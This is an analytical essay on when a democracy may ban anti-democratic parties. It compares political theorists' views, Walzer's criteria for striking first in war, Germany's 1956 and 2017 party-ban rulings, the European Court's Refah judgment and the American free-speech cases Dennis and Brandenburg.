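### What anti-democrats are still owed

*Democratic equality and militant democracy* centres on the objection that a ban violates political equality by giving some citizens less political freedom than others because of their aims. The political theorist Alexander Kirshner takes this objection seriously but still defends some bans. According to Nitzschner, Kirshner starts from the principle that everyone, including anti-democrats, has a right to participate.

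Democrats and anti-democrats both have an interest in influencing the laws they live under, and a person does not lose that interest by voting for an authoritarian party. Kirshner holds that people may pursue morally suspect ends in politics but may not interfere with other people's participation. If they do interfere, the state may step in, but only to restore everyone's ability to take part. It may not use the opportunity to make the country more democratic than it was before, or to get rid of people whose opinions the majority finds offensive.

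Kirshner would usually have the state act later than Rijpkema would. Rijpkema allows it to intervene when a threat appears, whereas Kirshner requires some interference with participation. If the imagined party's stewards keep opponents away from meetings, the police can act against the stewards, even if the party is at 1%. If the party wins a town council and removes a minority from the electoral register, the state can restore those voters and perhaps suspend the officials responsible. A full ban would be justified only if nothing milder could protect other people's participation, which will seldom be true of a small party.

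Schupmann objects to theories that treat restrictions as a last resort, because a movement may become too strong for legal measures in the meantime. A disciplined party can make this worse by obeying the law until it governs. Kirchheimer, a German jurist, had seen the far right do this under the Weimar Republic. He later favoured acting as soon as the law could identify a threat from how an organisation's goals related to its members' conduct, even if the organisation had broken no law and posed no imminent danger.

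A defender of Kirshner's view can reply that parties often interfere with participation in a town or region long before they can do so nationally, and a state that responds each time will learn a lot about them. But this reply does not help with a party that commits no violations until it has a national majority. A state that waits for violations runs a real risk of acting too late against such a party, and the defender has to say that the right to participate is worth that risk.

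*Antidemocratic Candidates and Democracy*, an essay published by Liberal Currents, argues that a party can do harm just by standing for election, which is a reason to act sooner. It discusses Kach, an Israeli party whose leader, Meir Kahane, ranked Arabs as inferior and proposed to transfer them by force. When such a party runs, its Arab opponents take part in an election that may lead to their own expulsion, while other voters face no comparable threat. The essay concludes that these opponents are not participating as equals, even though their votes count the same.

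This argument is a good answer to the claim that a party outside government can't have harmed anyone, but it could justify banning a party from its first day, however few votes the party expects. It could also cover many ordinary proposals, since elections regularly decide whether foreigners may stay or prisoners may vote. It works better against parties that target a minority than against a party that would abolish elections for everybody, because that party threatens all voters in the same way.

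### Who decides who the enemies are?

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman reject militant democracy for reasons close to Kelsen's, though they don't rely on his relativism. As Baume and Ragazzoni report their argument, a state that wants to exclude the enemies of democracy must first decide who they are, and therefore who belongs to the political community. The community can't make that decision democratically, because it would first have to know who is entitled to vote on it, and no earlier rule can settle the matter either. Every line between friends and enemies is therefore partly arbitrary. Whoever has the power to draw the line can use it to exclude ordinary competitors, and so damage democracy as its enemies would.

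If this is right, there is no right time for a ban. Waiting for better evidence would not help much, because the problem is who is entitled to judge that evidence. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman still accept that a democracy can make itself more secure, as long as the measures it takes are not more dangerous than the threat.

Baume and Ragazzoni answer that democratic procedures can draw such lines. In a referendum in February 2020, Swiss voters limited public debate by extending an anti-racism law to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation. But this example doesn't fully meet the objection, because opponents of the law could vote on it and remained free to campaign for its repeal. After a party ban, some opponents of the ban no longer have the party they would have campaigned through.

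A stronger reply is that a line can be arbitrary in borderline cases and still leave other cases clear. Lawyers may argue for years about whether a new electoral system is unfair, but a plan to stop holding elections is a clear case. Rijpkema's narrow grounds are meant to keep bans close to the clear cases. A government could still abuse them by misdescribing a rival's plans or leaving its own allies alone.

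Baume and Ragazzoni take that danger seriously. They mention that West Germany kept people with far-left sympathies out of the civil service, a practice that did not always clearly serve to protect democratic institutions. *Citizens as Militant Democrats* describes a related and long-standing complaint that militant democracy is elitist because officials protect the people from their own choices. Independent courts reduce the risk of misuse, but they may strengthen this second complaint, since most citizens have no part in choosing the judges.

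### Striking first in war

States face a similar problem when they expect an attack. A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that is about to begin, while a preventive war is meant to remove a danger that may develop later. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer rejects purely preventive war because its victims may be soldiers who have threatened nobody, and the attacking state will always face the charge that they were doing nothing wrong. But he thinks requiring a state to wait until an attack is imminent is too strict. He would let it strike first if the enemy clearly intends to injure it, active preparation has made that intention a real danger, and waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

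Walzer's example is the Six Day War of 1967. From mid-May Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, then announced that if war came, the goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to start the war, but he still regards Israel's first strike on 5 June as legitimate. Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay mobilized for long. Waiting would therefore have made Israel less able to defend itself, much as a democracy becomes less able to enforce a ban while a hostile party grows.

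The condition about intent applies reasonably well to parties. Walzer does not count political leaders' boastful ranting as a threat, and a democracy should not ban a party over one wild speech. A programme is better evidence, because in it the party tells voters what it would do with power. But a party can leave out aims it wants to hide, and officials then have to infer its intent from its conduct.

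The comparison is harder to apply to preparation. An army massed on a border, with its commanders promising destruction, has few innocent explanations. A party that wants to abolish democracy prepares by recruiting members, raising money and campaigning, but every other party does these things too. Walzer says that the military preparations of an ordinary arms race do not count as a threat unless they break an agreed limit, and ordinary campaigning seems to belong in the same category. To meet the condition, a party must do something more specific, such as forming a militia, planning to ignore court rulings, or training loyalists to take over the police and refuse to leave. Some of this may be legal, so a party can meet the condition without breaking the law, though not just by becoming popular.

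Whether waiting greatly increases the risk depends on how close the party is to controlling the bodies that could stop it. The imagined party is a long way off at 1% of the vote, but at 34% it can block constitutional amendments, and a year's delay may matter a lot. Walzer's condition also requires that nothing milder would work. A democracy that could still protect its courts and electoral commission, or cut the party's funding, would have to explain why those measures would not be enough.

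Walzer notes that states have no police to call, and he thinks this probably lets them fight sooner than an individual in a settled society could. A democracy facing a hostile party has police and courts, so it has reason to wait longer than a threatened state would. That reason disappears if the party is about to take command of the police. On this reasoning, the last safe moment to act comes before the party takes over the interior ministry, which may be years before it cancels an election.

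Bans also differ from preventive wars in ways that favour acting sooner. A ban kills nobody, and an independent court can decide whether the danger is real, whereas a state that goes to war usually decides that for itself. But both tend to spread distrust. If a government may exclude a rival because of what it might do in office, the rival has a reason to exclude the government first when it gets the chance. This could happen even if neither side originally wanted to abolish democracy.

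Some philosophers think that closeness in time is the wrong test. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that pre-emptive war differs from preventive war in how certain the violation of rights is, not in how soon it will come. If the same holds for parties, a democracy could act years ahead against a party that was sure to win and sure to abolish elections. But officials can almost never know this about a party, so a strict test of certainty would often require them to leave one alone even when it was a few weeks from government.

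## How does German law decide when a party is dangerous enough to ban?

If judges waited until a party was certain to abolish democracy, they would nearly always act too late, but banning parties for their opinions alone would restrict many people who threaten nobody. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court chose a point between these extremes in 1956 and a different one in 2017, although both times it was interpreting the same sentence of the Basic Law, the German constitution.

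### The word "seek"

Article 21(1) of the Basic Law guarantees the freedom to found political parties. Under Article 21(2), a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behaviour show that it seeks to abolish or undermine the free democratic basic order, or to endanger the existence of the Federal Republic. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can rule that a party is unconstitutional. Until it does, officials may not act against the party's existence, however hostile it is to the constitution.

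The free democratic basic order is much narrower than the constitution as a whole. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court limited it to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The judges left out federalism and the republic, because a centralised state or a constitutional monarchy can also be a free democracy. A party may propose replacing parliament with government by referendum, but not with a one-party state. But attacking just one of the three principles is enough, so a party that wants to deny some citizens equal rights cannot escape a ban by promising to keep elections.

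How early a party can be banned depends on the meaning of the verb *darauf ausgehen* in Article 21(2), which the court's English translation renders as "seek". In ordinary speech, people can seek things they will never get, so even a party with 300 members can seek to abolish democracy. The judges had to decide whether the verb has this ordinary meaning in the article or implies some prospect of success.

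### The Communist Party judgment of 1956

In November 1951 the West German government applied for bans on two parties. One was the Socialist Reich Party, which closely resembled Hitler's party in its structure, members and ideas. According to *Germany’s New Militant Democracy Regime*, the judges had little difficulty with that case, and they banned the party in October 1952. They did not ban the other, the Communist Party of Germany (KPD), until August 1956. By then its electoral support had plummeted, which cast doubt on the need for a ban.

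The judges required more than communist opinions to ban a party. The German original of the 2017 ruling, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 17. Januar 2017* (2017), restates their test. A party had to reject the highest principles of the democratic order, have an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards that order, and reveal a deliberate political course through its actions. The requirement for actions was not demanding, since leaders' speeches setting out the party's programme could count, and nobody had to show that the party had committed or attempted a crime.

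A party that met these conditions was unconstitutional even if it had no foreseeable prospect of achieving its aims, so the KPD's decline during the proceedings made no legal difference. An application to ban such a party could not be premature, though it could still come too late.

### From hostile aims to "qualified preparation"

The court first reconsidered the rule in the second case against the NPD. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, decided in December 2012 to apply for a ban and filed its application a year later. The judges held a three-day hearing in March 2016 and ruled on 17 January 2017.

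The judges began with the party's real aims, whatever it claimed in public. Judges can infer these from a party's programme, its leaders' speeches, its training materials and its newspapers. The leaders' actions generally count as the party's own. An ordinary member's behaviour counts only if it is political and the party approved or tolerated it. Crimes committed by people outside the party, in a climate of hatred that it helped to create, count against it only if there is a more specific link, such as practical help or the involvement of party members.

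Hostile aims alone are not enough for a ban, because Article 21(2) prohibits organisations, not beliefs. The party must go beyond professing its aims and act on them systematically, so that its actions amount to what the court calls "qualified preparation" for undermining or abolishing the democratic order. This requires continuous work on a hostile political plan and a recognisable connection between the party's actions and the result it wants.

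A party's preparation to abolish democracy can be entirely legal. The Bundesverfassungsgericht reasoned that criminal law deals with what individuals have already done, while the Basic Law's framers wanted the state to be able to act sooner. They were responding to the Nazi tactic of "legal revolution", in which a party uses permitted means to take power. Speeches, rallies and election campaigns can therefore count as preparation if they serve a plan to abolish democracy. This condition is easier to meet than the one Walzer sets for striking first in war, under which ordinary campaigning would probably not count as preparation.

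### Possible, though not yet probable

The judges also declined to require a concrete danger, meaning a situation that will probably lead to the abolition or undermining of the democratic order if nobody intervenes. One reason was that Article 21(2) uses the word "endanger" only for the existence of the Federal Republic, whereas other articles, including the one on using the army inside Germany, expressly require an impending danger to the democratic order. The judges also pointed out that a ban might come too late to be enforced, and that it is usually impossible to say exactly when a danger has become concrete.

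Up to this point, the reasoning is close to that of 1956. The court then added potentiality, the requirement of specific and weighty indications that success is at least possible. The Bundestag's *Das NPD Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 17 Januar 2017* notes that this expressly goes beyond the older requirement of a combative attitude, though the ban remains a preventive measure. The judges reasoned that democracy does not need protection from a party that cannot succeed, and that a provision which curtails democracy to save it should be read narrowly.

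Potentiality requires that a party have enough influence to make success possible and that it use that influence. A party does not meet this test if it has money but does nothing, or if it is active but nobody listens.

The required chance of success is low. In the English translation, the party's success must not appear "entirely unlikely", but the German phrase, *nicht völlig aussichtslos*, is closer to "not completely hopeless". In terms of the earlier model, the judges ask roughly whether the applicant can prove that q, the chance that the movement would abolish democracy if left alone, is more than negligible. They do not have to decide whether q is 2% or 10%, which nobody could do. But this test cannot distinguish between two parties that both have some chance of success, even if one is far more dangerous.

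To decide whether success is possible, judges make an overall assessment of the following:

- the party's condition, including its membership and whether this is rising or falling, its organisation, its finances, and its ability to mobilise people and run campaigns
- its effect on society, which includes election results, publications, alliances and networks of supporters
- the public offices and seats it holds
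- the means and strategies it uses
- anything else that bears on whether it could achieve its aims.

The court did not weight these factors or set a minimum for any of them. Most are easy to observe, though. Officials can count a party's seats and estimate its membership, while they may argue for years about what its leaders secretly want.

### Force and fear

A party with no chance of electoral success can still meet the requirement. If it uses force or commits crimes to achieve its aims, the court will normally conclude that it is "seeking" to undermine the democratic order, and will treat the force as a weighty indication that the party may succeed. The same applies if the party creates an "atmosphere of fear" that is likely to keep people from taking part freely and equally in politics. It can do this without breaking the criminal law, and the effect can be confined to one region. But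 the threat must be objectively serious, and it is not enough that people feel threatened.

Suppose the imagined party has 1% of the national vote, but most of its members have moved to one valley. They patrol the streets at night and stand outside councillors' homes until nobody else will run for the council. The party's low national vote would not protect it from a ban. Kirshner would also let the state step in, because the party is interfering with other people's participation, but he would first ask whether a milder measure than a ban could restore that participation.

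Treating local intimidation as evidence of likely success makes more sense given that Article 21(2) also covers undermining the democratic order. Where people no longer dare to stand for election, the party has already undermined that order locally, even if it is hardly closer to governing the country, so nobody needs to forecast the next national election.

### Why the court does not weigh the costs of a ban

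German courts normally require restrictions on rights to be proportionate. They ask whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden on the people affected is out of proportion to the benefit. The NPD wanted the judges to apply this test to party bans, while the Bundesrat argued that it did not directly apply.

The judges agreed with the Bundesrat. In their view, Article 21(2) lists all the conditions for a ban, and if a party meets them, the court must declare it unconstitutional and dissolve it. The court cannot weigh the benefits of a ban against its harms, so it has to protect parties by reading the conditions strictly.

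The potentiality requirement seems to partly replace a proportionality test. Höhner and Jürgensen (2017), in *Europäisierung des Parteiverbots*, quote one of the judges, Herbert Landau, who noted during the examination of experts that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights requires a ban to be proportionate. He asked how anyone could meet that requirement without some indication that the party might achieve its aims. It is hard to see how dissolving a party with no prospect of success could be proportionate to the danger, and the question no longer arises because the new test does not allow such a party to be banned.

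The refusal matters a great deal for parties that do have a chance. Suppose the imagined party, at 15% of the vote, meets every condition, and the judges expect a ban to cause riots and drive thousands of supporters underground. They would still have to ban it, and could not tell the government to try a milder measure first, although Ashworth and Zedner would require that of any preventive power. The court does not consider C, the harm that a restriction does. Only the politicians who decide whether to apply for a ban can take it into account, and they are also the party's competitors.

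One advantage of this arrangement is that judges do not have to estimate the political consequences of a ban. That is the kind of forecast they are least qualified to make, and a large party could try to influence it by threatening unrest. The court also said that the legislature was free to create milder sanctions, and parliament soon did so with the rule on party funding.

### How the test applied to the NPD

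The NPD met the first two conditions for a ban. It wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community", in which people of foreign descent would have almost no rights. In its programme, the party said that foreigners had a duty to return home and no right to stay in Germany, and its leadership claimed in a brochure that an African or Asian could never become German. The judges also found clear parallels to National Socialism. They treated these as evidence of the party's aims, but held that similarity to the Nazis could not replace any of the conditions for a ban.

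The party also worked towards its aims systematically. It had branches in all sixteen federal states and a "four pillar strategy" for winning over people's minds, the streets, the parliaments and the rest of the far right. According to the Bundesrat, it held 192 events in 2015 with a total attendance of 23,000. The court accepted that these activities were qualified preparation, so the outcome depended on potentiality.

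The figures on the party's strength, all from the Federal Constitutional Court, were very poor:

| Measure | The NPD's record |
|---|---|
| Members | 28,000 in 1969; 3,240 in 1996; 7,014 in 2007; 5,048 at the end of 2013 |
| Federal elections | 4.3% in 1969; 1.3% in 2013; no seats |
| Saxony | 9.2% in 2004; 5.6% in 2009; 4.9% and no seats in 2014 |
| Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania | 7.3% in 2006; 6.0% in 2011; 3.0% and no seats in 2016 |
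| European Parliament | 1.0% and one seat in 2014 |
| Municipal councils | 367 seats out of more than 200,000 |

The party's chairman told the court that membership had recently grown by 8%, but the party remained weak. In more than fifty years the NPD had never stayed in a state parliament permanently, and no other party in the federal or state parliaments was willing to work with it. The Federal Constitutional Court wrote in its official summary of the ruling, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), that success by democratic means appeared "entirely impossible".

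The Bundesrat had put more weight on the party's local strongholds, where its share of the vote reached 27.2%. The judges noted that most of these places were very small, and that in some of them even such a high share won no seats. The party got no more than 7% in any of the relevant districts. In Anklam, a town the Bundesrat had described as a zone of far-right dominance, the party held two of 25 council seats, and several local groups were campaigning against it.

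The party could not make up for this outside the councils either. Its protests against asylum seekers sometimes drew large crowds, but people stayed away once they realised who was behind them. The first three torchlit marches in the Saxon town of Schneeberg drew more than 1,500 people, but the fourth, in which the NPD took a more prominent role, drew only about 250. Holger Apfel, a former chairman, told the court that the public had always overrated the party and that the party had staged scandals in parliament to look more effective than it was. A party facing a ban has an obvious interest in such testimony, but the attendance figures and election results supported it.

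The remaining question was whether the NPD pursued its aims through force or intimidation. Officials had recorded 1,031 offences against homes for asylum seekers in 2015, of which 177 were violent, but the judges would not attribute them to the NPD merely because it had stirred up hostility to foreigners. The Bundesrat also listed 57 convictions of party officials over 25 years, but many had no political background or concerned petty offences. The judges counted about twenty acts of violence involving members or supporters over more than a decade, mostly scuffles at the edge of political events, and did not see a general tendency to use force.

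The judges were similarly strict about evidence of intimidation. Far-right residents had become the majority in Jamel, a tiny village in the north-east, but the court considered it a special case that could not be generalised to larger places. The mayor of Tröglitz, a small town, had resigned after an NPD politician announced a march past his house. The judges said he may well have felt threatened, but that marching along an approved route does not in itself prevent anyone from taking part in politics. They acknowledged that some of the party's behaviour could cause understandable fear, but left that behaviour to the police and the criminal courts.

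The court found that neo-Nazi groups that threatened the NPD's opponents acted on their own, so it generally did not count their threats against the party. These strict attribution rules have a weakness, because a careful party could benefit from such groups for years as long as it gave them no orders or help. But a looser rule would let the state dissolve a party for crimes the party never wanted, and a hostile government could use that against almost any party with violent admirers.

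The judges unanimously rejected the application to ban the NPD, but they also refused to make the state reimburse the party's legal expenses. They explained that the party was working systematically to abolish the democratic order and lacked only "potentiality", meaning a realistic prospect of achieving its aims.

### Does the court leave enough time to act?

The main objection to the 2017 judgment is that it protects a party while it is weak and leaves little time to ban it before it is too strong. Once the party's success becomes possible, the government or parliament has to notice, agree to apply for a ban, and win in court before the party can resist the ban or take over the government.

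Past proceedings suggest that a decision may take a long time. The KPD case lasted almost five years, and the NPD ruling came four years after the Bundesrat decided to apply for a ban. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, less than five years after his party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928. The state may also know less about the party during the proceedings, because it must withdraw its informants from the leadership, and it cannot base its case on material they helped write. But the court had little reason to hurry in the KPD and NPD cases, and it can work faster, as it did when it banned the Socialist Reich Party in about a year.

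The court answered that a state may act early. It explicitly rejected a requirement to wait until the abolition of democracy is probable. The Basic Law is meant to prevent another rise like that of the Nazis, and a state that waits that long may fail to prevent one. The judges thought acting this early was compatible with European human rights law, even though the European Court refers to a "sufficiently imminent" danger.

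The NPD's history suggests how early the period might start. In the second half of the 1960s the party quickly built a national organisation and held 61 seats in state parliaments, and in 1969 it came within a percentage point of entering the federal parliament. A court applying the 2017 test could plausibly have found potentiality then. Yet nobody banned the party, and it won no seats in state or federal elections for the next 35 years. So the test probably allows the state to act earlier than the last few months before a takeover, but it could still produce false alarms.

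The jurist Thorsten Kingreen doubts that the court still allows a party to be banned before it poses a concrete danger. As Molier and Rijpkema report, he argues that the judges have in effect required such a danger by demanding specific and weighty indications about an individual party. If he is right, the period for action is much shorter than the court claims.

Kingreen's argument seems to confuse the strength of the evidence with the size of the danger. Strong evidence can show that a party has only a modest chance of getting into government. For example, if a party has 12% of the vote, growing membership and one possible coalition partner, these specific facts show that it might do so, even if it probably won't. Kingreen may still be right in practice, because judges who have to find the indications "weighty" may not be convinced until the danger is considerable.

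*12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil*, a German commentary on the ruling, makes a different criticism. It points out that no fascist party has ever won an absolute majority in an election, so the NPD's inability to win one means little. The commentary calls the court naive for ignoring the party's other methods and accuses it of treating the party's present weakness as permanent.

The charge about other methods is not quite fair, since the judges considered coalitions, street protest, violence and intimidation at length. The charge about permanence is stronger. The judges left room for a later ban by saying that indications of success were "currently" lacking and that the party's conduct did not "yet" show a tendency to violence. But they also saw no sign that its fortunes would change, mainly because of its past results. A long record of failure is decent evidence about a fifty-year-old party. Past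 results would be much weaker evidence about a new party, or about an old one during an economic collapse.

A party's potentiality can also change much faster than a court can decide a case. The NPD's isolation counted heavily against its chances, but other parties can end such isolation within a week of an election. Molier and Rijpkema ask how judges should treat a party with a substantial number of seats that every other party refuses to govern with. The 2017 judgment does not settle this, because the NPD was so far below any plausible threshold that the court did not have to specify one. The wording favours a ban, since such a party might succeed. But a government that is unsure of winning may wait for better evidence, partly because a failed application would let the party claim that the highest court had cleared it. The period for action may therefore start later in practice than it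 does in law.

Molier and Rijpkema think this uncertainty is tolerable. They accept that the list of factors helps judges select the relevant facts but not weigh them, and that nobody can calculate exactly when a party reaches the threshold. In return, parties have more protection than they had under the 1956 rule. This exchange is reasonable if most hostile parties stay small, as the NPD did, but it looks worse if the next one grows as fast as Hitler's.

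Some critics would not mind a short period for action. Kingreen also objects to the court's reliance on the Weimar Republic. He points to historical research that questions whether the Nazis dismantled democracy legally and puts more emphasis on the lack of democratic spirit in the 1930s. If Weimar fell mainly because too few people wanted to defend it, its history is a weaker argument for early bans. Meier goes further in *Wie weiter mit dem Parteiverbot* and describes the party ban as a problem that many Germans mistake for a solution. He thinks democracies are good at integrating their enemies, and his prime example is Joschka Fischer, who went from the militant left to foreign minister. But Fischer joined a party that accepted elections, so his career is weak evidence of what happens when a whole party rejects them and keeps growing.

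A state can save some time by collecting evidence of a party's aims while the party is still weak, since that evidence does not depend on the party's size. Officials would then have only potentiality left to prove later. In the NPD case, the judges examined the party's aims and strategy in full and found against it on both. If the party had started to win elections again, the next applicant could have begun with those findings. Officials would have much less time to build such a record against a party that rose from nothing in four or five years.

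## How near must the danger be in other courts?

A party banned in Germany can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The judges there apply the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that allows a state to restrict freedom of association only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". Before a state bans a peaceful party, they require the danger to be imminent, meaning close at hand and not merely possible. American judges also use the word "imminent" when they decide whether the state may punish people for advocating revolution, but they mean a much closer danger.

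### A party that had already led a government

The European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003) is the leading European judgment on when a state may ban a party. Refah, an Islamist party founded in 1983, won about 17% of the vote in Turkey's 1991 general election. In December 1995 it won about 22% and 158 seats, becoming the largest party in parliament. In June 1996 it formed a coalition with a centre-right party, and its chairman, Necmettin Erbakan, became prime minister. That November it won about 35% in local elections. A January 1997 poll put its support at 38% and suggested it might win 67% at the next general election, roughly four years later.

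In May 1997 a state prosecutor asked Turkey's Constitutional Court to dissolve the party for undermining secularism, and the court did so the following January. By then Erbakan had resigned under pressure from the army. The evidence came mostly from speeches. Erbakan had proposed that citizens live under the law of their own religious community, several deputies had called for sharia, and some had mentioned the use of force.

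Refah's lawyers argued that the party had taken no step towards a plurality of legal systems while in government, that no member had tried to use force, and that some of the speeches were years old. The Turkish government replied that Refah had never governed alone and so had never had the chance to carry out its plans.

The judges in Strasbourg required plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was "sufficiently imminent", but held that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its policy. They found that Turkey's Refah party had a real chance of governing without a partner to restrain it, and that it was unrealistic to expect its most radical aims to appear in a coalition programme. Old speeches could count as evidence too, because a party's aims may become clear only over many years, while its chances of achieving them grow. The judges therefore did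 not criticise Turkey for not acting earlier, before the danger had taken shape, or for acting before Refah tabled its bills. They were unanimous, although a smaller panel of the same court had upheld the ban by only four votes to three in 2001.

So "sufficiently imminent" covered a danger that might have been years away. The poll was also weak evidence, since one survey is a poor guide to an election four years later. The judges conceded that some polls are unreliable but still treated the figures as a sign of Refah's growing influence. One of them, Anatoly Kovler, agreed with the result but found the use of polls "rather strange in a legal text". As Hogan notes, nobody knows whether the court would have upheld the ban without the forecast.

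Although Refah led the government and one of its vice-chairmen was minister of justice, a prosecutor could still apply to ban the party and a court could still order the ban. Under Germany's rules on who may apply, a coalition like Refah's could probably have blocked the application. How long a state can wait before banning a party therefore depends partly on who may apply for the ban. The army's pressure on Erbakan may also have made the ban easier to enforce, but few democracies would want to rely on such pressure.

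### Does the German test fall short of the European one?

When the German court introduced potentiality in 2017, it said its test agreed with European case law. The legal scholar Lasse Schuldt disagrees in *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* (2018). He thinks European law influenced the judges and probably saved the NPD from a ban, but that they stopped short of what the Convention requires.

The German judges inferred from Refah that states have some freedom to choose when to act. Schuldt answers that this freedom is limited, and that the European judges were discussing a danger already "established and imminent" when they said that a state need not wait. The German judges also argued that the risk to democracy can be imminent even when the party's success is not, a distinction Schuldt finds incomprehensible.

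They then pointed to two Spanish cases in which the European court had upheld bans on Basque parties regardless of their size. Schuldt thinks they misread these cases. Under the European case law, a party must use legal and democratic means, and the changes it proposes must be compatible with democracy. The Basque parties failed the first requirement because they had close links to ETA, an armed separatist group, so the European court did not need to ask how near they were to power. This reply is convincing, because a case about a party linked to terrorists is little help in deciding how near the danger from a peaceful party must be.

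Finally, the German court cited the Weimar Republic and the framers' wish to allow early bans. Schuldt accepts that a country's history matters, but notes that in a Romanian case the European judges held that a communist past could not by itself justify a restriction. He adds that such arguments weaken as more time passes since the dictatorship.

The judgment in Refah gives the German court more support than Schuldt allows. The European Court of Human Rights said that national authorities are better placed to judge when to ban a party. And if an election four years away can make a danger imminent, the two tests are closer than their wording suggests, though probably still different. A party with 12% of the vote might meet the German test of potentiality, but Refah was far stronger than that.

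The 2017 judgment banned no party, so the disagreement did not reach the court in Strasbourg. But a cautious German government might still wait to seek a ban until a party came closer to Refah's strength, for fear that Strasbourg would rule against a ban the German court had granted.

### Learned Hand's formula

American courts developed their tests mainly in criminal cases, where people faced prison for what they had said or taught. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld a conviction for circulating leaflets against conscription. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress may prevent.

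This was less strict than it sounds. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), U.S. Chief Justice Fred Vinson described the leaflets as an "insubstantial gesture" towards insubordination. Holmes and his colleague Louis Brandeis later demanded a stricter test. In 1927 Brandeis wrote that a danger is present only if the harm may come before there is time for full discussion.

In 1949 a jury convicted the defendants in *Dennis*, eleven leaders of the American Communist Party, of conspiring to organise the party and to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Nobody accused them of attempting a revolution. An encyclopedia entry, *Dennis v. United States*, explains why this made the case difficult for Learned Hand, who wrote the appeal court's opinion. He had to apply the "clear and present danger" test, but prosecutors had offered no evidence that a revolution was a present danger.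 According to Middle Tennessee State University's reference article *Dennis v. United States*, Hand asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy must wait.

Judge Learned Hand said courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction of speech needed to avoid the danger. Suppose a speaker is urging an angry crowd to storm the town hall tonight. There is a 60% chance that the crowd will do it, and the harm would be 5 on some common scale. A small party teaches that the government must one day fall by force. The chance that it will ever start a revolution is only 1 in 1,000, but the harm would be 10,000. Punishing either the speaker or the party's leaders does a harm of 4. The expected harm is 3 from the speaker and 10 from the party, so the test would allow a court to punish the party's leaders but not the speaker.

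The discounted evil is 3 for the speaker and 10 for the party. Under Hand's formula, the state may imprison the party's leaders but not the speaker. It could imprison them even if the chance of revolution were 1 in 2,000. It also doesn't matter whether the revolution might come next month or in thirty years, because the formula has no term for time. Hand had asked how long a government must wait, but his formula only compares acting now with never acting. It leaves out the third policy in the expected-cost model, waiting for a clearer sign.

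Vinson adopted the formula in an opinion that three other justices joined, and the court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. He wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He also rejected the probability of success as the criterion, because even a hopeless uprising would do physical and political damage. The formula therefore applied to an attempted revolution, which is much more likely than a successful one. The German court now takes nearly the opposite view of peaceful parties and does not ban them if they have no chance of success.

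Vinson cited the party's strict discipline, uprisings in other countries, and tense relations with states that shared its ideology as evidence that the danger was great enough. The defendants had attempted nothing between 1945 and 1948, but he thought this didn't matter because the group was ready to act when its leaders told it to. A government could say the same of almost any disciplined group that believes in revolution, though it may have been true of this one. The trial judge had told the jury that if they found the defendants guilty of the conspiracy, he would hold as a matter of law that the danger was sufficient. In practice, this came close to presuming the danger from the party's aims, as the German court did in 1956.

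### Why *Brandenburg* closed that route

The Supreme Court adopted a much stricter rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Some people at the rally carried guns. An Ohio court convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

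*Brandenburg* reverses both results in the example. The state may punish the speaker at the town hall, because he wants the crowd to attack tonight and it probably will. But it may not punish the party's leaders merely for teaching that the government must fall one day, however terrible a revolution would be. Hand's formula lets a large enough harm make up for a tiny probability and a distant date, whereas *Brandenburg* requires the state to prove imminence and likelihood in every case. The justices did not formally overrule *Dennis*, but a prosecutor can no longer rely on the formula to punish advocacy of a remote revolution.

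There are good reasons for such a rule. Nobody can tell whether the chance of revolution is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and in a frightened country judges may accept almost any estimate. They can tell much more reliably whether a speaker told an angry crowd to attack at once. The rule also leaves opponents time to argue against a party that plans to act in ten years, which is a better remedy than suppression if Brandeis was right.

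But *Brandenburg* offers no protection against a party that takes power legally. Whether the imagined party had 1%, 15% or 34% of the vote, its leaders could promise that the next election would be the last, and this would not be incitement to imminent lawless action. The state could prosecute members who bought weapons or planned attacks, since the rule protects only advocacy, but it could not punish the leaders for seeking votes for that programme. Someone who thinks argument and elections will defeat such a party can accept this risk, but anyone who fears another legal revolution like that of 1933 will think the rule makes the state wait much too long.

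### How parties respond to an uncertain threshold

Hogan compares three thresholds for banning a party, which he calls presumption, potentiality and imminence. If the imagined party is peaceful and a court has already found its aims hostile to democracy, the three thresholds would probably give these results.

| Threshold | At 1% | At 15%, without allies | At 34% and growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption (Germany, 1956) | Ban | Ban | Ban |
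| Potentiality (Germany, 2017) | No ban | Probably a ban | Ban |
| Imminence (Strasbourg, 2003) | No ban | Probably no ban | Probably a ban |

Hogan thinks presuming the danger was easier to justify in the 1950s, when West Germany's institutions were new and fragile, but is arbitrary today. Suppose a party wants an electoral law that would make voting harder for some people. To decide whether this makes the party anti-democratic, judges would have to ask what the law would do if passed. They would then naturally ask how likely the party was to pass it, and would no longer be presuming the danger.

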